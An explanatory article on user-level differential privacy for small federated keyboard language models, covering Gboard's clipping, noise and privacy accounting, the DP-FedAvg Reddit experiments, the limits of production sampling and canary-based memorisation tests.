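# User-level differential privacy for small language models trained across many devices

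## What is being protected, and how the protection is measured

User-level differential privacy mathematically guarantees that removing one person's entire contribution from the training data would leave every possible outcome of training almost as likely as before. Its best-documented use is in phone keyboards, whose small language models learn from what millions of people type. These models are trained through cross-device federated learning, in which a server coordinates the training of one shared model while the text stays on the phones. Most of the published evidence comes from Gboard, Google's keyboard app.

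### A small model and one round of training

A phone keyboard shows a few guesses at the next word. The model that produces them uses the words typed so far to give every word in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Gboard models that are recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word and keep a running memory of it. These models have a single layer of 670 units, and they have 2.4 million parameters with a vocabulary of 10,000 words or 6.4 million with 30,000 words.

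Limits on speed and memory keep the models small. A key press should produce a visible result within about 20 milliseconds, according to *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019). In *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024), McMahan, Xu and Zhang put typical on-device language models at under ten million parameters.

Developers want to train these models on real typing because people write differently in messages than on Wikipedia. The data also needs no labelling, since the word that someone types next is the right answer. The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced. One round runs as follows:

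1. The server sends the current parameters to a group of m devices. In practice a phone takes part only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi.
2. Each phone splits its stored text into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the prediction error changes fastest, and moves the parameters a small step against it.
3. The phone subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and sends back the difference, Δ. This model update is a list of d numbers, one per parameter.
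4. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model and begins the next round.

Phones take many small training steps before sending an update because sending data is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less, and this method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending one gradient per round.

### What leaks although the text stays put

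The text never leaves the phone, but the update sent to the server and the finished model sent to everyone who uses the keyboard can both reveal it.

The 2016 paper notes in a footnote that, for some simple models, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words the user entered. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed that updates to Gboard's own next-word model, which they extracted from the app, also reveal the words a user typed. Their attack uses the last layer, where each of the 9,502 vocabulary words has its own parameter. Training raises the score of a typed word and lowers the scores of all other words, so the gradient is normally negative for typed words and positive for the rest. An attacker needs only to compare the model before and after training and check the sign of each parameter's change. On a six-word test sentence, the six typed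 words were the only ones with negative gradients.

To recover the word order, Suliman and Leith gave the updated model each recovered word as the start of a sentence, allowed only recovered words to follow, and took the most probable continuation each time. They then kept the sentences to which the model assigned a much higher probability after the update than before. In tests with 16 to 256 short text messages, word recovery stayed accurate regardless of the batch size or the length of local training. Sentence reconstruction was less consistent and improved with longer local training.

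The attack requires a single phone's separate update. The sum of updates from thousands of phones is harder to attack, though McMahan and colleagues did not think it immune. At the time of the attack paper, Gboard did not use cryptography to hide individual updates from the server. A year later, Xu and colleagues reported doing so for two models.

Hiding the updates does not stop the finished model from memorising a phone number or an address from one person's typing. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, state that federated learning does not by itself address this. For language models more generally, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, point to a large body of work in which researchers extracted exact copies of training text from production models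 by querying them. Researchers have tested keyboard models for the same effect by planting secrets in the training data. Such tests can find leaks but cannot rule out ones that nobody thought to test for.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy sets a limit on leakage that holds against every attack, including those not yet invented. Let M be the whole randomised training procedure, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit of data, and let S be any set of possible trained models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all such D, D′ and S,

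Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Either dataset can take either role, so the two probabilities stay close in both directions. Smaller ε and δ mean a stronger guarantee.

Suppose an attacker knows everyone else's data and wants to find out whether one particular person's text was used to train the model. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε. For ε = 1 that factor is about 2.7, so a 50% suspicion can rise to at most 73%. For ε = 9 it is about 8,100, and the same suspicion can rise to 99.99%. ε = 9 therefore guarantees little protection against an attacker this well informed, though it still limits suspicions that start very low, since a one-in-a-million suspicion can rise to at most 0.8%. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) uses a convention in which ε = 10 counts as reasonable and ε = 1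 as strong.

The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the e^ε limit fails. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in the worst case, a procedure could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ. The expected number of exposures among n records would then be δn, so δ should be far below 1/n. Google's keyboard work uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For the largest Gboard population that Xu and colleagues estimated, 16.6 million devices, the expected number of exposures would be less than 0.002. Gaussian noise, the kind used in this field, does not fail this abruptly, because where the limit for one ε fails, a limit with a somewhat larger ε still holds.

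A model with this guarantee can still learn what many people have in common. If thousands of users adopt a new slang word, the keyboard may suggest it to all of them, because the suggestion does not depend on any one person's typing. The guarantee also holds whatever anyone later does with the model, provided they do not use the private data again. For example, Gboard's inline phrase completion reuses the next-word models, so the same ε applies.

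### One word, one device, one person

A privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one unit of data. Most early work on private machine learning protected a single training example. That is nearly worthless for a keyboard model, because each typed word is an example and one person may supply many thousands of them. If someone types a password thirty times, protecting one occurrence still leaves the other twenty-nine in the training data.

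A theorem on group privacy extends the protection of one example to k examples together, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. An (ε, δ) guarantee for one example becomes (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) for k. Ponomareva and colleagues work through a mild case with k = 20, where ε = 2 and an unusually small δ of 10⁻²⁴ become ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

If someone has typed 5,000 words under a guarantee of ε = 1 per word, the converted ε for that person is 5,000. The factor e^5000 in the conversion has more than 2,000 digits, so any practical δ becomes far greater than 1, and the bound is empty because probabilities never exceed 1. A total of ε = 1 for this person would require ε = 0.0002 per word. In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) called this route prohibitive and set out to protect each user's whole history directly.

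Federated averaging makes user-level protection fairly natural. A participating phone sends the server one update per round, however much text it holds, so a limit on the update limits the influence of all the text behind it. However, the system can't tell which devices belong to the same person. The guarantees for Gboard are therefore device-level, and they equal user-level guarantees only for people with one device.

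Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two units. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) discuss the similar case of a person with two accounts, whose effective ε might go from 1 to 2. This protection is weaker but still meaningful. True person-level protection would need a perfect and permanent identifier for every person in the data, which they think is essentially never available in practice. Facts about one person can also appear in other people's data. If five relatives all write about one relative's illness, that fact is in five users' data, and its protection under group privacy has roughly five times the ε.

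Definitions also vary in how two neighbouring datasets differ. Under add-or-remove, one dataset has a unit that the other lacks. Under replace, one unit is replaced by any other. Under zero-out, the unit stays in both datasets but contributes only zeros in one of them.

In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing a number or setting it to zero changes the sum by at most 1, whereas replacing −1 with 1 changes it by 2. An ε of 5 under replacement is therefore about as strong a guarantee as an ε of 2.5 under the other two definitions, and a comparison that ignores this can be wrong by a factor of two. Google's keyboard papers use zero-out at the level of the device. Zero-out means practically the same as add-or-remove but keeps the size of the dataset fixed. Under add-or-remove the size changes, so the number of participants also becomes a secret, which makes the analysis harder.

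### Clipping and noise

To satisfy the definition, the server has to know the most that one device can change the result. Mathematicians call this the sensitivity: the largest distance between the outputs for two neighbouring datasets. A raw model update has no useful limit of this kind, since unusual text can produce a very long one. Each phone therefore clips its update to a fixed clip norm ζ before sending it:

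Δ′ = Δ · min(1, ζ/‖Δ‖).

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With ζ = 5, an update of length 20 shrinks to length 5 and keeps its direction, while an update of length 3 is unchanged. If the server adds up the clipped updates, zeroing out one device's update changes the sum by at most ζ, so the sensitivity of the sum is ζ.

The Gaussian mechanism then adds noise to every entry of the sum, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ = zζ. The noise multiplier z sets the strength of the protection. The server then divides the noisy sum by m, the number of contributing devices.

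For the British English model, Xu and colleagues used ζ = 5, z = 7 and m = 6,500. Fresh noise at these settings would have a standard deviation of 35 in each entry of the sum, or about 0.005 after division by m. Because the model has 2.4 million parameters, the noise vector as a whole has a length of about 8, while the average of the clipped updates can be no longer than 5. Training can still succeed because the useful part of the updates points in similar directions from round to round, whereas independent noise does not.

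The choice of ζ is a compromise, because too small a value takes away most of the influence of phones whose data could improve the model a lot, while too large a value adds more noise. Including more devices in each round reduces the noise in the average without weakening the guarantee for anyone who takes part in that round. This is a large part of why the method suits companies with millions of users.

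### Adding up the rounds

A phone may contribute to several rounds, and each contribution reveals a little more. The simplest rule adds up the ε values and the δ values, but it overstates the total badly. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a measure that adds up far more tightly: zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP. It describes a procedure by a single number ρ and requires, for every α > 1 and all neighbouring datasets, that

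R_α(M(D), M(D′)) ≤ ρα.

R_α is the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. It equals 1/(α − 1) times the logarithm of the average of (P/Q)^α over outcomes drawn from Q. A larger α puts more weight on rare outcomes that would reveal whether a person's data was used.

For the Gaussian mechanism the definition reduces to

ρ = sensitivity² / (2σ²).

If the sensitivity is ζ and σ = zζ, then ρ = 1/(2z²), which does not depend on the clip norm. Switching from zero-out to replacement doubles the sensitivity, and since ρ is proportional to the sensitivity squared, this multiplies ρ by four for the same noise.

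When a procedure has several steps, their ρ values add. With z = 7 and fresh noise each time, one contribution costs ρ = 1/98, or about 0.0102, and ten contributions cost 0.102. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰ that total corresponds to ε ≈ 3.2. Someone who instead converted each of the ten steps to an ε first, and then added those, would report about 10.3 for exactly the same training. (Noise that is correlated across rounds needs a different calculation, in which the sensitivity refers to the whole run.)

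The conversion from ρ to ε uses the formula

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The formula is derived from the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of training producing the model it did with one person's data and the probability without that data. With Gaussian noise and a worst-case pair of datasets, the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. The formula gives the value √(2 ln(1/δ)) standard deviations above the mean, which the loss exceeds with probability below δ.

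McMahan and Thakurta reported ρ = 0.81 for a Spanish next-word model, the first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee. For a chosen δ, this converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε = 0.81 + 2√(0.81 × 23.03) ≈ 9.45.

Under the same distribution, the average loss is 0.81, which corresponds to a factor of only about 2.2. Factors above 20 would occur in roughly 4% of training runs, and a factor near e^9.45 in fewer than one in ten billion. An ε of 9 from Gaussian noise is therefore much less alarming than the definition alone suggests, because the definition allows a procedure to reach its limit every time.

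Xu and Zhang give a lower ε of 8.9 for the same ρ and δ, because the formula is only an upper bound and numerical accounting gives a tighter one. The most exact method in common use works with privacy loss distributions. Software stores the full distribution of the loss for each step, combines the steps numerically, and finds the smallest ε that fits the chosen δ. For a single Gaussian release with ρ = 0.81, this method gives an ε of about 8.55, below the published 8.9. For ρ = 0.89, it gives ε = 9.01, matching the 2023 paper by Xu and colleagues. Reported ε values that differ by a few tenths may therefore reflect only different conversions, so ρ is the safer number to compare.

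### Whom the user has to trust

In central differential privacy, the server receives the clipped updates, sums them, and adds noise before anyone else sees the result. Users must trust the operator to do this correctly and not to look at or keep the individual updates. The guarantee covers only the released model, so it does not protect users from an operator who runs the attack of Suliman and Leith. The 2023 Gboard models use central differential privacy. Xu and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but may study whatever it receives.

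In local differential privacy, each phone adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it, so the user has to trust only the software on the phone and not the operator. But if the central approach needs noise of standard deviation σ on the sum of the updates, the local approach needs that much on every update. With 6,500 phones, this makes the noise in the sum about 80 times larger. Suliman and Leith tried adding noise to individual updates as a defence and found that it helped little until it had substantially degraded the model.

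Distributed differential privacy aims for the accuracy of the central approach while requiring less trust in the server. Each phone adds only a small share of the noise, about σ/√m, which is too little to protect its update alone. The server can access only the sum of the updates, which contains the full amount of noise. Secure aggregation or trusted execution environments can enforce this limit. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the total of many updates, while trusted execution environments are server hardware that hides data from the server's operator. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, present the approach alongside Google's work on Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts which text someone wants to select.

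Even here, the user must trust the cryptography or the hardware, and trust that enough other phones add their share of the noise. Suliman and Leith raise a more awkward objection to secure aggregation as Google designed it. Phones must verify one another through a system of digital keys, and in practice the company that runs the server also runs that system.

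## 2017 to 2018: the first language models with user-level guarantees

A Google team trained the first language models with a strong user-level guarantee in 2017. *Learning Differentially Private Language Models Without Losing Accuracy* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) described DP-FedAvg, a form of federated averaging that clips each user's update and adds fresh noise in every round. The team tested it on a next-word model small enough for a phone. When they presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2018, they retitled it *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* and claimed in the abstract "only a negligible cost in predictive accuracy" rather than no loss.

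### One round of DP-FedAvg

Suppose there are N users with equal weight. A round runs as follows:

1. The server tosses a biased coin for each user and includes that user with probability q. The number of participants therefore varies from round to round around an average of qN.
2. Each selected user's copy of the model takes several gradient steps on that user's text.
3. After every local step, the program clips the accumulated change, so that the update never grows longer than the clip norm ζ.
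4. The server adds up the updates and divides the sum by the fixed number qN, however many users took part.
5. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation zζ/(qN) to every entry of this average and applies the result to the shared model.

Clipping can limit the length of the whole update, treated as one vector (flat clipping), or the length of each layer's update separately (per-layer clipping). Some layers in a deep network may change much more than others, and with flat clipping, a large update to one layer shrinks the updates to all the rest. McMahan and colleagues' model had 11 parameter vectors, so their per-layer version limited the update to each vector to a length of ζ/√11, which keeps the length of the whole update at or below ζ.

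The fixed denominator in step 4 keeps the sensitivity low. Ordinary federated averaging divides by the actual number of participants, which changes when one user is added or removed. If only one user is sampled, that user can move the average by as much as ζ. Such a round is extremely unlikely when the server expects thousands of users, but sensitivity is a worst-case measure, so the noise would have to be scaled to ζ. With a fixed denominator of qN, one user changes only the sum, by at most ζ, so the sensitivity is ζ/(qN). For 5,000 expected users, this is 5,000 times smaller than ζ.

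The drawback is that the average is slightly too large or too small when the number of participants differs from qN. With 5,000 expected users, the number typically deviates by about 70, or 1.4%. McMahan and colleagues also tried dividing by the actual number, with a lower limit on the denominator. This doubles the bound on sensitivity for the same denominator, because one user can affect both the numerator and the denominator. The team kept the fixed denominator because both versions trained equally well.

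### Why random selection strengthens the guarantee

Privacy amplification by sampling occurs because each user is left out of any given round with probability 1 − q, and a round cannot leak information about a user who is not in it.

Let P₀ be the probability of some outcome of the round if the user stays out, and P₁ the probability if the user takes part. Suppose the noise alone ensures that P₁ is at most e^ε · P₀. An observer who does not know how the coin fell faces a mixture of the two cases, with probability (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁. This exceeds P₀ by at most the factor

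1 − q + q·e^ε = 1 + q(e^ε − 1).

The amplified guarantee ε′ satisfies e^ε′ = 1 + q(e^ε − 1), and δ shrinks to qδ. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) uses one general method to derive this rule and its counterparts for other ways of sampling.

If q is 0.65%, as in the main 2017 result, a guarantee of ε = 1 falls to about 0.011, which is close to multiplying by q, but ε = 10 falls only to about 5. Sampling therefore helps most when each round already has a fair amount of noise. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) gives an example with typical settings for training across devices, in which amplification improves ε from about 100 to about 1 over a whole training run.

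The gain disappears if the observer learns who took part. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (McMahan, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) points out that even the exact number of participants has to stay secret or have its own noise added.

### The moments accountant

Amplification alone does not give a useful total ε over thousands of rounds. The main 2017 setting had z = 1, q = 0.65%, 4,980 rounds and a total δ of 10⁻⁹. Dividing δ among the rounds leaves so little for each that the noise alone gives ε ≈ 6.7 per round. Sampling lowers this to about 1.9, and simple addition over the rounds gives a total above 9,000, whereas McMahan and colleagues reported 4.6 for the same procedure.

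They got this figure from the moments accountant, which Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, had developed for DP-SGD. DP-SGD protects single training examples by clipping each example's gradient and adding noise to the sum. The accountant keeps much more information about the privacy loss than one pair (ε, δ) per round. If L is the privacy loss of a round, the accountant calculates, for many positive values of λ,

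α(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)],

where E is the average over possible outcomes, and takes the largest result over all neighbouring datasets.

The privacy losses of successive rounds add up, so the terms e^(λL) multiply. Because every round has fresh noise, the average of the product is at most the product of the worst-case averages. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, and T identical rounds cost at most T·α(λ). To return to the usual guarantee, the accountant uses Markov's inequality, which says that a positive quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k. This gives

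δ = min over λ of e^(T·α(λ) − λε).

The software tries a range of λ and keeps the best result. Abadi and colleagues found that values up to 32 were enough.

This is close to the accounting behind zCDP, since α(λ)/λ is the Rényi divergence of order λ + 1. But zCDP uses a single number ρ to bound the divergence at all orders, and the benefit of sampling fades at high orders. The moments accountant keeps a separate total for each λ, so it can use the orders at which sampling helps.

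For Gaussian noise with sampling, the main term of α(λ) is proportional to q²/z². Its sum over T steps grows with q²T, and ε grows roughly with q√T. Abadi and colleagues gave an example with q = 1%, z = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The accountant gave ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps and 2.55 after 40,000, so four times as much training about doubled ε. The strong composition theorem, the best general rule available before then, does not take into account that the noise is Gaussian, and it gave 9.34 and 24.22.

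The 2018 follow-up by McMahan, Andrew and colleagues describes software that separates this calculation from training. A ledger records each sampling step and each addition of noise, and the accountant processes the ledger afterwards. If someone later proves a tighter bound, developers can recalculate an old training run's guarantee without repeating the run. Google released the code as TensorFlow Privacy.

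### The Reddit experiment

McMahan and colleagues used public Reddit posts, which they could group by author. They removed users with fewer than 1,600 words and cut everyone else's text to exactly 1,600. This left 763,430 users and about 1.2 billion words.

The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of recurrent network, with 1.35 million parameters. It represented each word by 96 numbers and carried a memory of 256 numbers from word to word. Using the same word representations for input and output made the model about 40% smaller but slightly reduced its quality. Training started from random parameters, although the team thought starting from a model trained on public text would be better in practice.

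The vocabulary of 10,000 words came from a separate collection of web text, which avoided the need for a private method to find the most frequent words in the private text. Accuracy was the share of 75,122 words from held-out posts that the model's top guess got right. Words outside the vocabulary always counted as errors.

In each round, a participating user's text went through the model once, in 20 batches of 80 words. The team then introduced the changes needed for privacy one by one:

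- Replacing a fixed group of 100 users with a random group averaging 100 had no significant effect on training.
- Clip norms between 10 and 20 had at most a small effect.
- Noise with a standard deviation of 0.024 in each entry of the average did almost no harm early in training. Later on, anything above 0.012 slowed progress somewhat.

With 100 users per round, these amounts of noise, which the model could tolerate, were far too small for privacy. At ζ = 20, a noise multiplier of 1 requires a standard deviation of 20/100 = 0.2 in the average, which destroyed accuracy. The solution was to include more users in each round, which reduced the noise needed in the average.

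Without privacy, the model reached 17.5% accuracy in 4,120 rounds of 100 users. With privacy, it reached the same accuracy in 4,980 rounds, using ζ = 15, noise of 0.003 in each entry of the average and 5,000 expected users per round. The private model had a guarantee of (4.6, 10⁻⁹).

The noise multiplier z behind this guarantee can be calculated from the other settings, but the calculation depends on how users are weighted. DP-FedAvg allows each user a weight between 0 and 1 based on how much text they have, and it divides the weighted sum of updates by q times the total weight of all users. In this experiment every user had 1,600 words and a weight of 1, so the denominator was the expected number of users per round, 5,000, and z = 0.003 × 5,000 / 15 = 1.

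The team also ran the accountant for an imagined population of 10⁸ users, with the same number of users per round. The table gives the results for three noise levels, all with z ≈ 1.

| Noise in each entry of the average | Clip norm ζ | Expected users per round | Accuracy | ε for 10⁸ users, δ = 10⁻⁹ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003 | 15 | 5,000 | 17.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.006 | 10 | 1,667 | 17.04% | 0.99 |
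| 0.012 | 15 | 1,250 | 16.33% | 0.99 |

The noisier settings mainly save computation. Moving from the first row to the last cuts the number of users per round to a quarter and lowers accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. It also lowers ε, because each user is less likely to take part in a given round. With the actual 763,430 users, the last setting gave (ε, δ) = (1.97, 10⁻⁹) after 3,000 rounds.

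The figures for 10⁸ users involve no new training. They also keep δ at 10⁻⁹, which is less conservative for so many users because δ times the number of users is 0.1, compared with less than 0.001 for the Reddit data.

The accuracies in the table are estimates too. Training with thousands of users per round took a lot of computation, so McMahan and colleagues trained models with about 100 users per round and kept the noise in the average the same. A run with 100 users, ζ = 15 and noise of 0.003 has z = 0.02 and offers no meaningful privacy. To check that using fewer users didn't change the accuracy, they trained two models with noise of 0.012, one with 100 expected users per round and the other with 1,250, and found almost identical accuracy throughout. This is good evidence, but it comes from a single pair of runs at a different noise level. The 17.5% at ε = 4.6 is therefore a well-founded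 estimate, not the measured accuracy of a model trained on 5,000 users per round.

### Paying in computation

The non-private run processed 412,000 user updates (4,120 × 100), whereas the private one would process about 24.9 million (4,980 × 5,000). The ratio of these totals gives the paper's figure of roughly 60 times the computation. Each Reddit user would contribute an average of about 33 times per training run, compared with about 0.5 times without privacy.

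McMahan and colleagues found that the model with noise of 0.003 was only 0.13 percentage points less accurate than the non-private baseline. They also trained one model on public social media posts and another on private data closer to real keyboard use, then evaluated both on the keyboard-like data. The model trained on public posts was 2.5 points less accurate. This comparison may matter more to a keyboard developer than the 0.13-point loss, since the practical alternative to private training on real typing is often ordinary training on other data.

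An average could still hide damage to particular words. Rare words receive fewer useful updates, so noise might push the model towards very common ones. The team counted how many of each model's top ten guesses were among the 10, 50 or 100 most frequent words. The counts differed little until the noise was strong enough to reduce overall accuracy. The models damaged by that noise resembled less noisy models of the same quality.

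Local training also helped limit privacy loss by reducing the number of rounds needed. The team compared DP-FedAvg with a variant in which each user sends a single gradient per round, and the variant needed many more rounds to reach the same accuracy. With z = 1 and 5,000 users per round, ε was 3.81 after 3,000 rounds and 8.92 after 20,000.

McMahan and colleagues concluded that, with enough users, privacy requires extra computation rather than reducing accuracy. A large population allows large cohorts, which dilute the noise, while keeping each cohort a small fraction of the whole, which preserves the privacy amplification from sampling. A developer with only 5,000 users could include all of them in every round, but would then get no amplification.

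Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, reached a similar conclusion independently. They also clipped each client's update, added Gaussian noise and used the moments accountant, but drew a fixed number of clients per round. The task was to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. Each client held 600 images, mostly of two digits. At ε = 8, accuracy was 78% with 100 clients, 92% with 1,000 and 96% with 10,000, compared with 97% without privacy.

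The larger populations contained no new images. With 10,000 clients, each image appeared about 100 times, so the improvement came from spreading the noise over more clients, not from more varied data. Computation also rose, from 38,000 client updates in the non-private run with 100 clients to 209,500 in the 10,000-client run. The guarantee did not cover the clip norm, which Geyer and colleagues set to the median length of the unclipped updates without adding noise to that median. They acknowledged that this was, strictly speaking, a violation of privacy.

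Neither experiment involved real phones. The Reddit training was a data-centre simulation with a known number of users, all available at any moment and each drawn with exactly the intended probability. *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020), which McMahan co-wrote, later described such results as coming from "idealized simulated FL [federated learning] environments".

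The reported ε depends heavily on this idealisation. If an observer knew which rounds a person had joined, 33 contributions at z = 1 would give ρ = 16.5 and an ε of about 53 instead of 4.6. Phones are not always available, so a server cannot draw the random sample needed for the ε of 4.6 to hold.

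## 2019 to 2020: a production keyboard model trained with noise but no certified guarantee

In 2020 a Google team reported training a Spanish next-word model for Gboard on real phones, with clipping and noise much as in DP-FedAvg. The team declined to state an ε because the server could not draw the random sample that the calculation requires.

### How phones become available

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described Google's production system. A phone tells the server it is ready when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server picks at random among the phones then connected and tells the others when to try again. Google calls this scheduling pace steering, and in large populations it prevents too many phones from connecting at once.

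In a mostly American population, four times as many phones took part in the busiest hour as in the quietest, because phones tend to be idle and charging at night. *FedScale* (2021) found a similar daily cycle in a separate record of 136,000 users, whose phones stayed available only for short periods.

The mix of users also changes with the time of day. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a Gboard model for search suggestions, meant for users in the United States and Canada. Many phones in and around India are set to American English by default, and their owners never change it. These phones made up much of the cohort during the American day, when it was evening in India, so the model's error rose during those hours and fell at night.

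Even if the server invites phones at random, the ones that contribute to a round are also not a random sample, because slow phones are less likely than fast ones to report before it closes. Between 6% and 10% of phones drop out, so the server typically invites 130% of the number it needs and closes the round when enough have reported. In one population that Bonawitz and colleagues logged, 75% of training sessions ended in a successful upload, while 22% finished too late for the server to accept the result.

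### What is lost without random sampling

Privacy amplification requires every user to have the same known probability q of joining each round. The server can't ensure this because it can't contact a particular phone, and it doesn't know how many phones exist, since they take part without a user identity. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) called the required sampling "nearly impossible in practice".

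Suppose a phone is available in only a tenth of the rounds but is ten times as likely to be picked in those. On average it joins as many rounds as a phone that is always available, but an observer who knows when its owner sleeps can ignore the rounds when it is unavailable. Since ε grows roughly with q√T, where q is the probability of being picked in a round and T is the number of rounds, multiplying q by ten and dividing T by ten multiplies ε by √10, or about 3. A server could still calculate a guarantee if it knew these figures for every phone, but no server does.

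The safe alternative is to assume that the observer knows exactly who joined each round. For McMahan and colleagues' Reddit model, this assumption raises ε from 4.6 to about 53 for someone who joins the average number of rounds, 33.

Even an ε of 53 requires a hard limit of 33 rounds per user. Under random selection, a few of the 763,430 users would by chance join 60 rounds or more, and 60 rounds give an ε of about 80. Without a limit, the calculation must cover a user who joins every round, which raises ε to about 2,900.

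More noise could bring ε back down, but the cost is enormous. Suppose N users take equal turns, so that each joins mT/N rounds. For a total privacy cost of ρ, the noise in each entry of the average update has standard deviation

ζ · √(T / (2ρNm)).

A larger cohort m dilutes the noise, but each user also contributes more often, so the noise falls only as 1/√m. Returning to ε = 4.6 requires ρ ≈ 0.23. To keep the noise at the 0.003 that the Reddit model tolerated, each round would need about 360,000 of the 763,430 users instead of 5,000.

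### The Spanish model

Ramaswamy and colleagues used DP-FedAvg anyway and treated the missing proof as a separate problem. Their model was a single-layer recurrent network with 1.3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. They assumed the server was trustworthy and aimed to protect users from anyone with access to the finished model.

The researchers chose the training settings in simulations on public posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, because tuning on private text would leak information. The best results came from clipping about 90% of the updates in each round. With a clip norm of 0.8, the model's top prediction was right for 24.15% of words (its top-1 recall), compared with 23.45% at a clip norm of 2.0 and 23.78% at 0.1. Momentum, in which the server carries part of its previous updates into the next one, had a larger effect. Without it,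 the best recall was 20.41%.

On real phones, the team trained for 2,000 rounds over about three weeks. Each round averaged updates from 20,000 devices, with a clip norm of ζ = 0.8 and noise of standard deviation 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in each entry of the average. These figures give a noise multiplier of z = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 20,000 / 0.8 = 0.8. The full noise vector had a length of about 0.036, less than 5% of the clip norm.

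In a live experiment, the team compared the network with Gboard's existing n-gram model, which predicts from counts of short word sequences:

| Measure | N-gram model | New model | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-1 recall | 10.24% | 11.03% | +7.8% |
| Top-3 recall | 18.09% | 19.25% | +6.4% |
| Share of suggestions that users tapped | 1.84% | 1.92% | +4.3% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last change runs from 2.2% to 6.5%, so the improvement is real but its size is uncertain. The n-gram model had an advantage because it drew on each user's own typing history. The experiment shows that the private model was worth launching, but not how much accuracy was lost to clipping and noise, because the team did not report a live comparison with the same network trained without them.

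Ramaswamy and colleagues did calculate what ε would have been under ideal random sampling. For their best estimate of the population, 4 million devices, it was 5.36. It would have been 9.86 for 2 million and 3.27 for 10 million, so even a perfectly random draw would have left ε uncertain by a factor of three. (They set δ to N^−1.1, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ for 4 million devices.)

Without amplification, the average phone in a population of 4 million would have joined 10 rounds, giving an ε of about 31. But the team could not claim 31 either, because pace steering only lowered the priority of phones that had recently taken part and did not cap how many rounds a phone could join. If a phone could join all 2,000 rounds, ε is nearly 1,900. Xu and Zhang later put the model in the weakest of three privacy tiers, which requires only a finite ε.

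### Testing with planted secrets

In place of a proof, the team tested whether the model memorised secrets that they had planted in the training data. The method comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. A tester adds a random phrase, called a canary, to the training text, trains the model as usual, and then compares the probability the model gives the canary with the probabilities it gives similar phrases that were never in the text. The canary's rank in this comparison measures memorisation. If R phrases were possible, its exposure is

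log₂(R) − log₂(rank).

A canary that the model has not memorised is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure is usually around 1. Each additional unit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news. The trained model gave this number a higher probability than any of the other billion possible numbers. They also tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence completion for email. A canary inserted 10,000 times became about 1,000 times more likely than a random phrase but remained too unlikely to extract.

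*Understanding Unintended Memorization in Language Models Under Federated Learning* (Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to simulated federated training. For the Spanish model, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran it on the production system. They created 27 phrases of five random Spanish words, such as "extranjera conciertos mercadeo cucharadas segundos", and put them on 189 synthetic devices that trained alongside real phones. Each phrase was on 1, 4 or 16 devices and accounted for 1, 14 or all 200 of the sentences on each of them.

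The synthetic devices were always available and did not follow pace steering, so each took part in about 1,150 of the 2,000 rounds, 10 to 100 times as often as a real phone. This made memorisation more likely than in ordinary use.

The team then gave the model the first two words of each phrase and tried two attacks. One ranked the true three-word ending against 2 million random endings. The other used beam search to search for the five most likely endings without knowing the true one.

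| Devices with the phrase | Copies per device | Expected times seen in training | Ranks of the three phrases | Found by beam search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1,150 | 637,000; 1.55 million; 1.6 million | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 14 | 16,100 | 1,600; 41,000; 542,000 | 0 of 3 |
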